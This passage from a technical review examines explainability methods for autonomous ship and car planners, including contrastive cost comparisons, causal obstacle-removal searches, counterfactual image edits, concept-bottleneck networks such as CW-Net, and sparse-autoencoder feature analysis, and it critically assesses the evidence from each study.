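| Cost | Starboard (proposed) | Port (foil) | Gain from choosing starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rule compliance | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Deviation from the route | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 15 | 8 |

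The largest gain is in rule compliance, so the officer would read something like "The starboard turn complies with Rule 14", the rule for vessels meeting head-on.

### What the sentence leaves out

This explanation has an advantage over the saliency maps and surrogates of the previous section because it uses the numbers the planner used to choose the route, so no second model can distort them. But the officer sees only one of the three differences. The sentence leaves out that the starboard turn takes the ship further off its route, which might matter to the officer of a late ferry.

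The sentence also doesn't show how close the decision was. Here the totals differ by 8, so the penalty for the extra deviation would have to rise from 1 to 9 before the port turn had the lower total. The officer could read the same sentence if the totals were 7 and 7.1. The sentence doesn't show how heavily the engineers chose to penalise a rule violation either, because the software replaces the 8 with a rule number.

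Without the rule cost, both routes in the example would cost 7, so the planner would have no reason to prefer starboard. The sentence therefore names a cost on which the decision depended, but this is not guaranteed. If the port turn had a collision risk of 9 instead of 3, the gain on collision risk would be 7, still less than the gain of 8 on rule compliance, and the sentence would not change. But starboard would now have the lower cost even without the rule cost, 7 against 13. Either cost alone would have been enough to decide the choice, as with the lorry and the bus. An officer who had read only about Rule 14 might wrongly expect the ship to turn to port wherever the rule allowed it.

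Jose and colleagues show one cost per comparison to avoid overloading the officer, which is a sensible aim when time is short. Adding the largest disadvantage and the difference between the totals would lengthen the sentence by a few words and remove some of the ambiguity.

### Testing the display with ship's officers

Jose and colleagues tested the display with four experienced mariners who held, or had held, senior deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm weather: one vessel approaching head-on, one vessel crossing, two vessels approaching head-on, and two vessels crossing. In the last, the ship had to give way to one of the two vessels. The participants could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the planner's proposal. Afterwards they rated the explanations from 0 to 10 on six questions and gave comments.

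All four officers accepted the proposals in both single-vessel encounters. Three declined the proposal for the two head-on vessels, and one declined in the last encounter. Those three wanted to contact the other vessels and then make a manoeuvre that breaks a COLREG rule. The planner could not call another ship, so comparing its candidate routes could not have answered their question.

The ratings suggest that the participants found the explanations useful for understanding the planner and liked having an alternative route to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough to make a decision. Their answers about reaction speed suggest extra workload, which the section on human supervision discusses more generally. One participant paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could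 shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

A study this small is good at finding missing features, such as the need for radio contact, which is a valuable discovery even if only three people mention it, but it is poor at establishing how common an opinion is. If only half of all officers found these explanations useful, four officers picked at random would all find them useful one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group without explanations, so it is impossible to tell from the accept and decline decisions whether the explanations changed anyone's mind. The participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested it, for example by asking them to predict the planner's next manoeuvre. Jose and colleagues warn that the novelty of the display may have raised the ratings.

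The conditions were also easier than those at sea. The planner knew the exact position of every vessel, there was no risk of running aground, and the simulated vessel was a highly manoeuvrable 8-metre boat. One participant expected explanations to be more valuable on large ships, which respond slowly and leave less room to correct a poor choice.

### When a network replaces the costs

Engineers wrote this planner's seven costs as formulas instead of using a neural network, so the explanation only has to look them up. If a network learned some of the costs from data, the comparison would still be exact, but it would not explain how the network arrived at those costs. The officer might read that the port turn has a higher collision risk without anyone knowing what in the radar picture made the network's estimate higher.

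The name of a learned cost may also be wrong. Training could produce a "collision risk" that mostly tracks the ship's own speed, much as some car planners rely on their speed reading. An engineer would have to test whether the name is accurate, for instance by adding a vessel on the port side in simulation and checking that the collision cost of a port turn rises. If the network combined the costs other than by adding them, the difference between two totals would no longer divide neatly into separate gains, and the engineer would need a rule for dividing it, such as the Shapley values described earlier.

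An end-to-end model that outputs a single trajectory has no scores to compare and may never have evaluated the foil. An engineer could score both trajectories with a separate hand-written formula and report that the port turn would have broken a rule. That may be correct about the two routes, but it is not evidence that the network avoided the port turn for that reason. To learn what the decision depended on, the engineer has to change the scene and run the network again.

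### Causes of a crash in a racing simulator

Elimelech and colleagues did this with a simulated car that drives along a track with obstacles. The car scans the track with lidar, and a neural network sets its acceleration and steering. The method removes obstacles and tests whether the car still crashes, without examining the network's internals.

Only obstacles that the car observed can count as causes, since an obstacle beyond the crash site cannot have influenced the steering. The obstacles offered as an explanation must also lead to the same crash. In one example, the researchers removed an obstacle and the car crashed elsewhere, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash. Engineers have to decide what counts as "the same" crash, which here means a collision with or close to the same obstacle.

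The 2026 paper covered only sufficient sets, which help engineers reproduce a failure. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, an October 2026 follow-up by Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, adds necessary sets, which help engineers prevent it. In its main example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient for the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 can take its place. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents it, although those two obstacles on their own would not cause it.

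The search for a necessary set runs as follows:

1. Replay the crash and list the obstacles that the car observed. Leave out the one it hit, because removing that would be a trivial answer.
2. Remove obstacles at random in 50 different combinations, simulate each one and keep those that prevented the original crash. Discard any combination that contains a smaller successful one.
3. Give each obstacle a "degree of responsibility", equal to 1 divided by the number of obstacles in the smallest successful combination that includes it. If obstacles 1 and 3 have to go together, each scores 1/2.
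4. Starting from the original scene, remove obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash changes.
5. Try subsets of the removed obstacles to find a smaller set that is still enough.

The responsibility scores only determine the order of the search, so even if they are poor estimates, the search eventually finds a set whose removal changes the outcome.

Simulation runs account for most of the cost. With 19 obstacles, of which 18 are removable, there are 18 single obstacles to try, 153 pairs and 816 groups of three. An exhaustive search that starts with the smallest groups therefore gets expensive quickly if no small group works. These are some of the reported averages for necessary sets, in two driving simulators:

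| Simulator and track | Obstacles | Exhaustive search, runs | Guided search, runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, lane shifts, short and wide | 18 | 300 | 66 |
| LiteRacer, sine wave, short and narrow | 19 | 2,816 | 2,076 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 19 | 340 | 324 |

The saving ranged from about 5% to 78% across the tracks, so the ranking is sometimes hardly worth computing. In the earlier search for sufficient sets, guidance from 200 random samples helped only in the scenes with more obstacles. The guided search took a median of 237 runs with 6 obstacles, where trying every combination took only 64, but with 15 obstacles it took 399 runs, compared with 1,152.

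Yaacov and colleagues also constructed counterfactual scenes from the necessary sets, by moving only the obstacles in a set until the car avoided the crash. With 400 simulation runs, which usually took 7 to 20 minutes, their method nearly always found a scene closer to the original than two competing methods did. On the sine-wave track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for a method that learns a model of the car's behaviour and 1.03 for random changes.

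Moving an obstacle slightly is often more informative than deleting it. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles was enough, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the older definition. Under the new one, obstacle 8 scored 0.90 and obstacle 0 scored 0.36, which correspond to changes of about 0.11 and 1.8. A small shift of obstacle 8 would therefore have prevented the crash.

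The same crash shows a limit of sufficient sets. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 were sufficient for it, but removing obstacle 0 prevented it even with 7, 8 and 9 still there, presumably because the car took a different line. A sufficient set is therefore sufficient on an otherwise empty track, but may not be when other obstacles are present. An engineer who builds new test cases from such a set has to simulate each one to see whether the crash recurs.

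By definition, removing a necessary set prevents the original crash, but the car may then hit something else, so the engineer also has to check that the car reaches the finish. The method also holds the track fixed, so it can never identify a sharp bend as a cause.

These results establish which obstacles the network's behaviour depended on, but not what the network computed. That is still a stronger result than a saliency map usually provides. This requires a simulator that reproduces the crash and gives the same outcome every time for the same scene. For a crash on a public road, building that simulation could be harder than the search.

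### Editing the picture until the decision changes

Where the input is a photograph, there are no obstacle coordinates to change, so researchers edit the image. The system in Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues' *STEEX* (2022) first divides a street photograph into regions such as road, cars, traffic lights and buildings. It describes the appearance of each type of region with a list of numbers, z, from which an image generator G can redraw the photograph. A search then adjusts z to minimise

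decision loss(M(G(S, z)), y) + λ × distance(z, z₀)

where M is the driving network, y is the decision the engineer wants to see, S is the layout of the scene and z₀ describes the original photograph. The first term pushes the network towards the other decision, and the second keeps the picture similar. The network's own weights do not change.

The network in this case classified photographs by whether the car could move forward, and did not steer a car. Turning a traffic light green or switching off the brake lights of the car ahead often changed its output, as one would hope. It was worrying that changing only the traffic light could produce "move forward" even though a stationary car blocked the way, and that a green gleam on the front of a building could also produce "move forward".

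STEEX cannot move objects because it keeps the layout fixed. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes that restriction with a generator that represents a scene as 40 "blobs", each with its own position, size and appearance. The search can shift a single car, remove it, or change its colour without moving it. For one photograph, it found that the network would have decided to stop if the car ahead had been closer and its brake lights clearer.

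Zemni and colleagues also tested whether such pictures help people. They trained a network to decide whether a car could turn right, and deliberately made it flawed, so that cars on the left also affected its answer. Forty participants studied some of its decisions, and half also saw the edited pictures. On new photographs, without any edited versions, that half predicted the network's answer correctly 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the others. This is better evidence than a rating of usefulness, because the participants had to predict the network's behaviour. When asked what they had understood about the network, 13 of the 20 who had seen edited pictures mentioned the left side and seven did not, while none of the other group mentioned it.

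### Images a vehicle could never meet

A search for the smallest image change that reverses a network's decision can produce an adversarial example, in which the change is too faint for people to notice. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in the meaning of the change. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) requires an edited image to change the decision, stay close to the original and look realistic. An adversarial example can meet the first two requirements without showing an engineer whether a traffic light or cyclist affected the decision.

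STEEX and OCTET rule out most invisible noise by accepting only images that their generators can produce, but these images are still imperfect. On a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, STEEX scored 58.8 for street scenes and between 22 and 27 for high-quality portraits.

More recent image generators can remove an object and paint in a convincing background. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used this technique to remove one object at a time from 210 nuScenes scenes, which gave them 3,062 pairs of images. They ran NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, an earlier version of the vision-language-action model described above, on both images of each pair and measured how far the predicted trajectory moved. Removing a red traffic light moved it by 0.76 metres on average, and removing a green one by 0.23 metres. In one scene, removing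 a tennis racket had a larger effect than removing any other object.

However, the ranking of objects within a scene was unstable. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with other random seeds, fewer than 6% of objects kept their exact rank, and only about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. They conclude that the model rarely depends on a single object. Random variation between runs could also explain some of the instability, and rerunning the unedited photographs with different seeds would show how much. Removing large objects had more effect than removing small ones, perhaps because a nearby bus matters more to a driver or because a larger edit disturbs more of the image. Repainting an equally large patch of empty road could distinguish these explanations.

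Even a flawless image edit can give the network inputs that could not occur together. Panda and colleagues set the images from all the other cameras to zero and supplied a single still picture, unlike the input the model would receive in a moving car. Gagvani and colleagues replaced the front-camera image but kept the car's recorded past motion and intended direction. This isolates the effect of the edit, but it can combine a red light added to the image with the recorded motion of a driver who saw a green one. The same problem can arise when objects are removed to test a model's written reasons, as in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), discussed in a later section.

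A response to an impossible input is still a fact about the network, but it may not predict anything the vehicle will do on the road. A simulator can make the inputs consistent by redrawing every camera's view for several seconds before the decision, although its images may differ from real ones. Some findings can be checked more simply against recordings. For example, if engineers learn that a green gleam on a building can produce "move forward", they can look for recordings of traffic lights reflected in wet walls or glass fronts and see whether the network makes the same mistake.

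## Explaining decisions through named concepts

Editing a scene can show what a network reacts to, but not how the network interprets it. The network that moved forward at a green gleam on a building may have treated the gleam as a traffic light, or it may respond to anything green. Researchers try to identify the interpretation by explaining decisions through concepts, which are properties of a scene that a person can name, such as "close to cyclist".

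Engineers can explain a planner's decisions through named concepts in two ways. They can choose the concepts in advance and build the planner so that every decision passes through them, or they can search a trained network for patterns it already uses and then name them. Both methods pair a number inside the network with a phrase, and the pairing can be wrong.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

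Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for building models that are interpretable by design. The title of Rudin's 2019 paper is also its conclusion: *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Its examples come mostly from criminal justice and medicine, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

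1. When a wrong decision can cost people their liberty or their lives, those responsible need to know the real grounds for it.
2. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model cannot be right everywhere. If it agreed with the model in every case, it would be just as good a model, and nobody would need the opaque one.
3. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because anyone can follow its own calculation.
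4. Interpretable models can usually be made about as accurate as opaque ones.

Few people would dispute the first premise for vehicles, but the argument also depends on the fourth. If an opaque planner had half as many serious crashes as a readable one, most passengers would choose the opaque planner.

Rudin supports the second premise by noting that if an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a reader cannot tell which cases those are. Even if all the outputs agreed, the explanation could rely on different features from the model. Journalists who studied COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, approximated its scores with a formula that included race. Rudin objected that COMPAS might instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The surrogate that braked for vans when the planner braked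 for cyclists made the same kind of mistake.

This premise applies to explanations that imitate the whole model, but an explanation can also be partial. If an engineer switches off the emergency brake in a replay and the car fails to stop, the engineer has learned one true fact about the cause without approximating the planner. The ship planner's display also gave a partial but correct explanation when it compared two routes exactly. Rudin's argument is a good reason to distrust surrogates, but it does not rule out experiments.

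Whether the third premise holds depends on the model's size and its inputs. A person can follow a single path through the docking ship's decision tree but can't keep all 312 leaves in mind. A rule such as "brake if a cyclist is within 30 metres" is only as clear as the measurement behind it, and in a car with cameras, an opaque network has to detect the cyclist and estimate the distance from pixels.

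### Does readability cost performance?

Rudin argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple. This is her answer to the usual objection that readable models drive worse. For example, a short list of rules about age and previous offences predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which can draw on more than a hundred factors. In the earlier example with ten yes-or-no features, about 17 million rules fitted the recordings perfectly. With so many rules, an engineer cannot know which one the network learned, but a readable one is probably among them.

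Rudin makes this claim most firmly for tables of meaningful quantities, such as ages and test results. A planner that receives a list of objects with positions and speeds is close to that case, unlike an end-to-end model that receives millions of pixel values. The evidence from vehicles is mixed. The docking trees did not dock well enough to replace the neural network they imitated. But researchers from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional added readable concepts to a planner with apparently almost no loss in driving performance.

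### How the Concept-Wrapper Network works

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) belongs to the family of concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of human-defined concepts and then make decisions from those predictions. Training such a model from scratch would mean giving up a planner that already works, and CW-Net is meant to avoid this. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) described it in a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and published a later version in *Nature* in September 2026.

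The original planner gives each candidate trajectory a score, called its reward, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest. CW-Net changes only the last part of this process:

1. The researchers freeze the planner, so that its weights no longer change, and read the activations in its middle.
2. A new network, the concept classifier, turns those activations into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
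3. A new reward layer replaces the old one and computes the rewards from the concept scores.

Two losses train the new parts. One measures how far the concept scores are from labels attached to recorded scenes, and the other measures how far the new planner's decisions are from the original planner's. These losses can conflict. With little weight on the label loss, a concept unit can encode whatever helps to reproduce the driving, while a heavy weight may make the driving worse wherever the list of concepts lacks something that the planner needs.

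A simplified case shows how a concept can determine a decision. Suppose the reward layer uses two concepts:

reward = 2 × making progress − 5 × approaching stopped vehicle

If the car drives on, the concept scores are 1 and 0.9, so the reward is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5. If it stops, the scores are 0 and 0.1, so the reward is −0.5. Stopping has the higher reward, so the car stops. If an engineer sets the second score to zero for both trajectories, the rewards become 2 and 0 and the car drives on, so the second concept caused the stop in this example.

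The version in *Nature* learned its concepts from 130 million labelled examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The preprint compared driving performance on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the work's senior authors, puts the difference in driving capability at less than 1% for the published version.

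The result is useful, but it supports Rudin's fourth premise only indirectly. CW-Net relies on an opaque network for everything up to the concepts, so nobody has shown that a readable planner could have learned to drive this well without one. The standard of comparison was also modest, since Tomov describes the planner in the road tests as an earlier, experimental version with "notable gaps".

### A traffic cone, a cyclist and a parked car

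The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with an experienced safety driver and tested it on a private track. In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov attributes the error to the planner's training data and calls it a hallucination.

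Removing the cone, an intervention that did not depend on CW-Net, refuted the driver's theory. CW-Net provided a new theory, which could be right in two ways. The frozen planner may have represented a stopped vehicle, or its activations may have represented something else that the concept classifier mislabelled. In either case, the display would have shown the same words and the car would have stopped, because the reward layer acts on the concept score whether or not the score is correct. But developers would need to repair the two faults differently.

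In another test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner had detected the cyclist, but CW-Net's explanations gave no sign that the planner was taking the cyclist into account, so the driver became more cautious. According to MIT News, follow-up analysis showed that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have ended in a collision, and the car stopped only because its emergency braking took over at close range.

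This is the most valuable of the road tests, since the driver changed a dangerous belief before anything went wrong, but it also depended on luck. In the preprint, the classifier's score for detecting cyclists was about zero, so the cyclist concept would not have appeared on the display whatever the planner was doing. Its absence was informative because the planner had no input features for cyclists, so the classifier had nothing to find. If the planner had represented cyclists well but the classifier had seen too few labelled examples of them, the concept would still have been absent, and the driver would have drawn the wrong conclusion. It took the follow-up analysis of the emergency brake, rather than the display, to establish which explanation was correct.

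In the test with a parked car, Kenny and colleagues instead ran the concept classifier in parallel with the original planner, so the concepts appeared on the display but did not affect the planner's decisions. CW-Net therefore gave a post-hoc explanation of the kind Rudin warns about, and its concepts cannot be assumed faithful on the grounds that decisions pass through them. The explanation may still have been right, but experiments would have to establish its accuracy.

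Road tests like these are case studies. They show that an explanation can correct a driver's mental model (beliefs about how the controller works and what it will do). They cannot establish how often an explanation would do so, or how often it would replace a correct belief with a false one.

### Predicting the car online

To test the explanations on more people, the researchers ran online experiments with non-experts. The preprint reports a study with 120 people. For the version in *Nature*, participants saw real driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, and according to MIT News, CW-Net's explanations significantly improved their ability to predict what the car would do.

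Such a prediction test, like the earlier one with edited photographs, measures whether an explanation is useful, not whether it is faithful. The dashboard lamp in the example of causal confusion would also help people predict that a car would keep braking, even though the lamp was not the reason for it. An explanation that merely accompanies the real cause can improve predictions as long as the two occur together. It would mislead participants in the unusual situations where one occurs without the other, which are the situations that matter most to a safety driver.

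### Testing the claim of causal faithfulness

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the final stage of the planner acts only on the concepts. Kenny told MIT News that this "provides certain guarantees around the explanations". The guarantee is real, but it covers less than a person reading the display might think.

The concept scores together are guaranteed to determine the rewards, but a particular concept on the display did not necessarily determine a particular decision. A third concept in the simplified example, "close to parked car", could have a score of 0.95 and a weight of −0.1. When the car drives on, this concept would score higher than "approaching stopped vehicle", yet it would change the reward by less than 0.1, and setting it to zero would not alter the decision. The preprint mentions a real case of this kind in a fourth road test, which Kenny and colleagues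 dropped, where the stopped-vehicle concept was active but had not caused the car's behaviour. A display that ranked concepts by their effect on the choice between trajectories would avoid this error, and the reward layer provides the numbers to calculate that effect.

The guarantee also does not cover the labels. In the preprint, the concept classifier's average F1 score was 0.31. A classifier could get this score if a concept was present 100 times and it found 31 of them, while also reporting the concept 69 times when it was absent. A unit this inaccurate still influences the car's decisions, but it cannot support the explanation on the display. If the unit for "approaching stopped vehicle" often responds to something else, the explanation "the car braked because it was approaching a stopped vehicle" may be false even when the unit's activation did cause the braking.

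Low F1 scores can make a classifier look worse than it is, because they depend on the threshold at which the classifier's score counts as a detection and tend to be low for rare concepts. The figure also comes from the 2024 preprint, and a classifier trained for the *Nature* version may be more accurate. But a safety driver would most need to know the accuracy for each concept, which matters more than the difference in driving performance.

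Another problem is leakage, where a concept score holds information that its label does not describe. Suppose the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" is 0.7 on dry roads and 0.9 on wet ones, and the reward layer makes the car brake only above 0.8. The display shows the same words in both cases, but the car brakes only on wet roads. Road wetness therefore affects the decision even though it is not one of the concepts. The second loss encourages leakage because it rewards the new parts for copying the original planner, regardless of how they do it.

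The preprint's results make leakage plausible. If the classifier often misidentifies what is in the scene but the planner drives almost as well as before, the reward layer is probably getting useful information from the scores that the labels do not capture. Engineers could check by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the reward layer, or by replacing the scores with the correct labels. The labels would be enough to account for the driving if it stayed the same, but if it got much worse, the reward layer had also been using information in the decimals.

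Even a perfect set of concepts would explain only the planner that contains it. CW-Net imitates the original planner's decisions, and an imitation can reach the same decisions for different reasons, as surrogates do. This matters to an engineer who uses CW-Net to diagnose the original planner, but not for a car that drives with CW-Net, because CW-Net is then the planner. The cyclist test also showed that neither planner accounts for what the emergency brake does.

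### Sparse autoencoders

CW-Net's list contains only concepts that someone thought to label. If a planner responded to mailboxes and nobody had labeled them, the list would not reveal it. The alternative is to search the network's own activations. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, mentioned earlier as a remedy for polysemantic units. It rewrites a layer's activations as a list of features, most of which are zero for any given input.

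Sharma used the standard form on the aircraft classifier described earlier. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

z = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Here z is the list of features and x̂ is an attempt to reconstruct x from them. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

mean squared error between x and x̂ + λ × mean of |z|

The first term keeps the features informative enough to rebuild the activations. The second penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input using as few features as possible. Sharma set λ to 0.01 and mapped 768 activations to 8,192 features.

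Each feature has its own direction in activation space, given by one column of W_d. In the earlier two-unit example, a cyclist produced the activations (−0.5, 0.87), and neither activation alone was enough to identify it. An autoencoder that had learned the three directions for pedestrian, cyclist and cone would turn these activations into the features (0, 1, 0) and reconstruct the activations exactly from those features. An engineer could then identify the cyclist from the second feature alone.

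The driving studies replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the k largest features. Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University kept 24 of 384. The layer they studied also has 384 units, so their autoencoder could rearrange mixed features but could not represent more features than the layer has units. Motzkus and Bernhard at the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO kept 64 of 256.

The autoencoder's training doesn't take into account how the planner uses the activations, so a small reconstruction error may affect the parts of the activations that matter most to the planner. Motzkus and Bernhard's autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the activations, but when the planner, GTRS, used the reconstruction, its driving score fell from 0.524 to 0.496. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines progress and comfort with penalties for collisions, leaving the road and similar errors.)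 Another version with 128 features reproduced 98.1% of the variation and lowered the score to 0.418.

### How a feature gets its name

An autoencoder's features are only numbered. A person gives feature 162 a name such as "yellow road markings", usually after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Sharma inspected the 50 image patches with the highest values for each feature. Motzkus and Bernhard first grouped features that tend to be active together, then looked at the top scenes for each group. They found groups for intersections, straight roads and following another vehicle.

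Looking only at the top examples shows when a feature is most active but leaves out the many scenes in which it is moderately active. It also cannot separate things that occur together. If the 50 top scenes all show a cyclist passing a parked van, the feature could represent either the cyclist or the van.

To make feature names more specific, Motzkus and Bernhard used an attribution method that maps each feature to parts of the camera image. They found that two features for "car ahead" responded to the same car at two different moments, because the planner receives both camera frames side by side. They also give several reasons to distrust these maps. For example, a feature may represent lighting or weather, which has no location in the image, or the map may highlight everything except the object the feature represents.

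The choice of autoencoder affects the names too. Motzkus and Bernhard preferred the version with 256 features partly because its individual features tracked the car's speed, acceleration and driving command more closely than those of other versions. This criterion is sensible, but it favours autoencoders whose features include what the researchers already expected to find.

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, used a scoring system instead of human inspection to name features. They studied driving world models, which both predict how a scene will develop and choose the vehicle's actions. Each feature is a "block" of up to four directions, and the calculation links neighbouring parts of the image because a road extends across many of them. To name the blocks, they prepared descriptions of 300 camera images, listing the vehicles,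 road surfaces and traffic lights and how they relate to one another. For each type of object, they then looked for the block whose activity best matched the object's location.

The matches varied widely. With the larger of two training sets, the best blocks for "road" had an average F1 score of 0.67, but the average over roads, cars, large vehicles and traffic lights was only 0.35, so the other three types must have averaged about 0.24. Software produced most of the reference descriptions, and people checked only a selection. Tao and colleagues stress that their measure describes agreement with the labels, not causal relevance.

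A feature can be active and correctly named without contributing to the decision. In one scene, Motzkus and Bernhard's feature for yellow markings at left turns was among the most active because the car could have turned left, but it counted against the trajectory the planner chose, which went straight.

### Removing a feature from an aircraft classifier

To find out whether a feature matters, an experimenter has to change its value, feed the altered reconstruction back into the network and see whether the output changes. Sharma did this for eight features with recognisable themes, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings, using the 50 images in which each feature was most active.

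Setting a feature to zero everywhere in the image never changed the predicted aircraft type, and it lowered the network's raw score for the correct type by 0.098 on average. Blurring the part of the photograph where the feature was active, along with its surroundings, lowered that score by 4.5 and changed the prediction in 22% of cases. When Sharma blurred a random area of the same size, the prediction changed in 4.5% of cases.

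The names therefore pointed to the right part of the picture, but no single feature determined the decision. The network may spread its evidence about landing gear over many features, in which case removing one has little effect on the decision. Sharma suggests removing groups of related features next. Likewise, an engineer who switches off the "cyclist" feature in a vehicle's planner and sees no change has not shown that the planner ignores cyclists.

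### Reading and steering a planner at Purdue

Gagvani and colleagues compared names and effects in a driving model more thoroughly than anyone else has. They built a planner that takes as input images from one front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a route intent (left, right or straight on). The motion and the intent set the starting values of a list of 384 activations, called the query. The planner then adds information from the image to the query in four steps, generates 50 candidate trajectories and selects the one with the lowest predicted error.

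An autoencoder trained on the final query produced four groups of features that tend to be active together. Gagvani and colleagues named each group based on the 50 scenes that activated it most strongly: slow driving straight on, fast driving straight on, slow left turns and slow right turns. The most active group indicated the route intent with 98.3% accuracy, although the autoencoder was trained without labels.

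The 98.3% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the route intent was one of the planner's inputs. The experiment recovered from the query something the researchers had put into it. Always guessing "straight on" would also have scored between about 78% and 89%. The accuracy was 99.8% for driving straight on, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, and these average 98.3% only if that share of the scenes involved driving straight on. The result does show that the autoencoder preserved a piece of information known to be in the query, which is a reasonable first check.

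Gagvani and colleagues recognised the problem and measured how much the features depend on the image. They ran 9,000 images with every combination of three route intents and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the route intent and the car's own motion alone. This measurement is useful because planners can score well by relying on the car's own speed.

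Next they steered single features by adding to one feature's value, leaving the others unchanged, and passing the result to the rest of the planner. The strongest feature for braking was number 137. In the 64 scenes where it was most active, raising it made the planned trajectory brake harder every time, by 0.7 standard deviations on average at the highest setting. Yet feature 137 belongs to the group that Gagvani and colleagues had named "high-speed straight driving". Someone who knew only that name would hardly have predicted this effect.

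Other features produced similar surprises. For 270 features, the researchers compared how each feature's activity correlated with the planner's behaviour in ordinary scenes and what happened when they raised the feature by hand.

| Behaviour | Features whose effect had the expected direction | Correlation between association and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways movement | 59.7% | 0.69 |
| Braking | 56.7% | 0.43 |
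| Curvature of the path | 40.3% | −0.29 |

Random guessing would get the direction right half the time. The correlations for sideways movement and braking are better than the percentages suggest, because features with a strong association were more likely to have the expected effect. For curvature, the direction was wrong more than half the time in ordinary scenes, which Gagvani and colleagues attribute to the measure's numerical sensitivity.

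They also compared steering with edited photographs. In one example, turning a green traffic light red activated a small set of features and changed the planned trajectory from driving on to a full stop. If those features transmit the red light's influence, raising them by hand should also produce braking. Across three kinds of edit (red lights, stop signs and added pedestrians), the direction matched in 61% of cases. The correlation was 0.17, which means that a feature's response to the edit explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The features respond to red lights and the planner stops for them, but these results leave most of the connection unexplained.

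Finally, Gagvani and colleagues used the features to improve the planner. They trained a small additional network to correct the predicted errors of the 50 candidate trajectories, which reduced the error of the selected trajectory by 3.44%. The same correction achieved 2.74% when based on the raw activations, and 2.86% when the autoencoder was replaced with an initially untrained encoder that learned along with the rest. The average error was 1.40 metres, so the autoencoder's advantage over either alternative was about a centimetre. Most of the improvement came from having a correction at all. A more accurate trajectory also would not show that the features are understandable, and all of these tests were open-loop.

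### Switching off three features at AUMOVIO

Motzkus and Bernhard aimed to correct errors without retraining. They set candidate features in GTRS to their average values one at a time and recorded how much each output changed. GTRS has separate outputs for collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and other parts of its driving score, which makes it easier to see what a feature affects.

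One experiment found that a feature for "car ahead" influenced the planner's score for obeying traffic lights. Cars often queue at lights, so the association is common in the recordings, but a car ahead doesn't always mean there is a light. The experiment established that the planner uses this association. An intervention inside the network cannot show whether the planner is right to use it, because that depends on the road.

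Motzkus and Bernhard then searched for harmful features. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several outputs, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three permanently to zero and tested the planner again:

| Measure | With autoencoder | With three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
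| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score was also higher than the 0.524 of the original planner, which had no autoencoder. Motzkus and Bernhard interpret the change as a shift from risky driving to more cautious driving that makes less progress.

Two comparisons would make this easier to judge. One is to switch off three other features, which nobody did. The choice of autoencoder alone can make a large difference, since one with 1,024 features scored 0.552 with nothing switched off. The other comparison is with a planner that just drives more slowly. Any change that reduced speed would probably lower both collisions and progress, whether or not it removed an error.

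The experiment also succeeded without names for the three features. Motzkus and Bernhard selected them for their effects on the outputs and did not say what in a scene activates them. A manufacturer could use the method to improve a planner and still be unable to tell a supervisor what had been wrong with it.

### Avoiding crashes in driving world models

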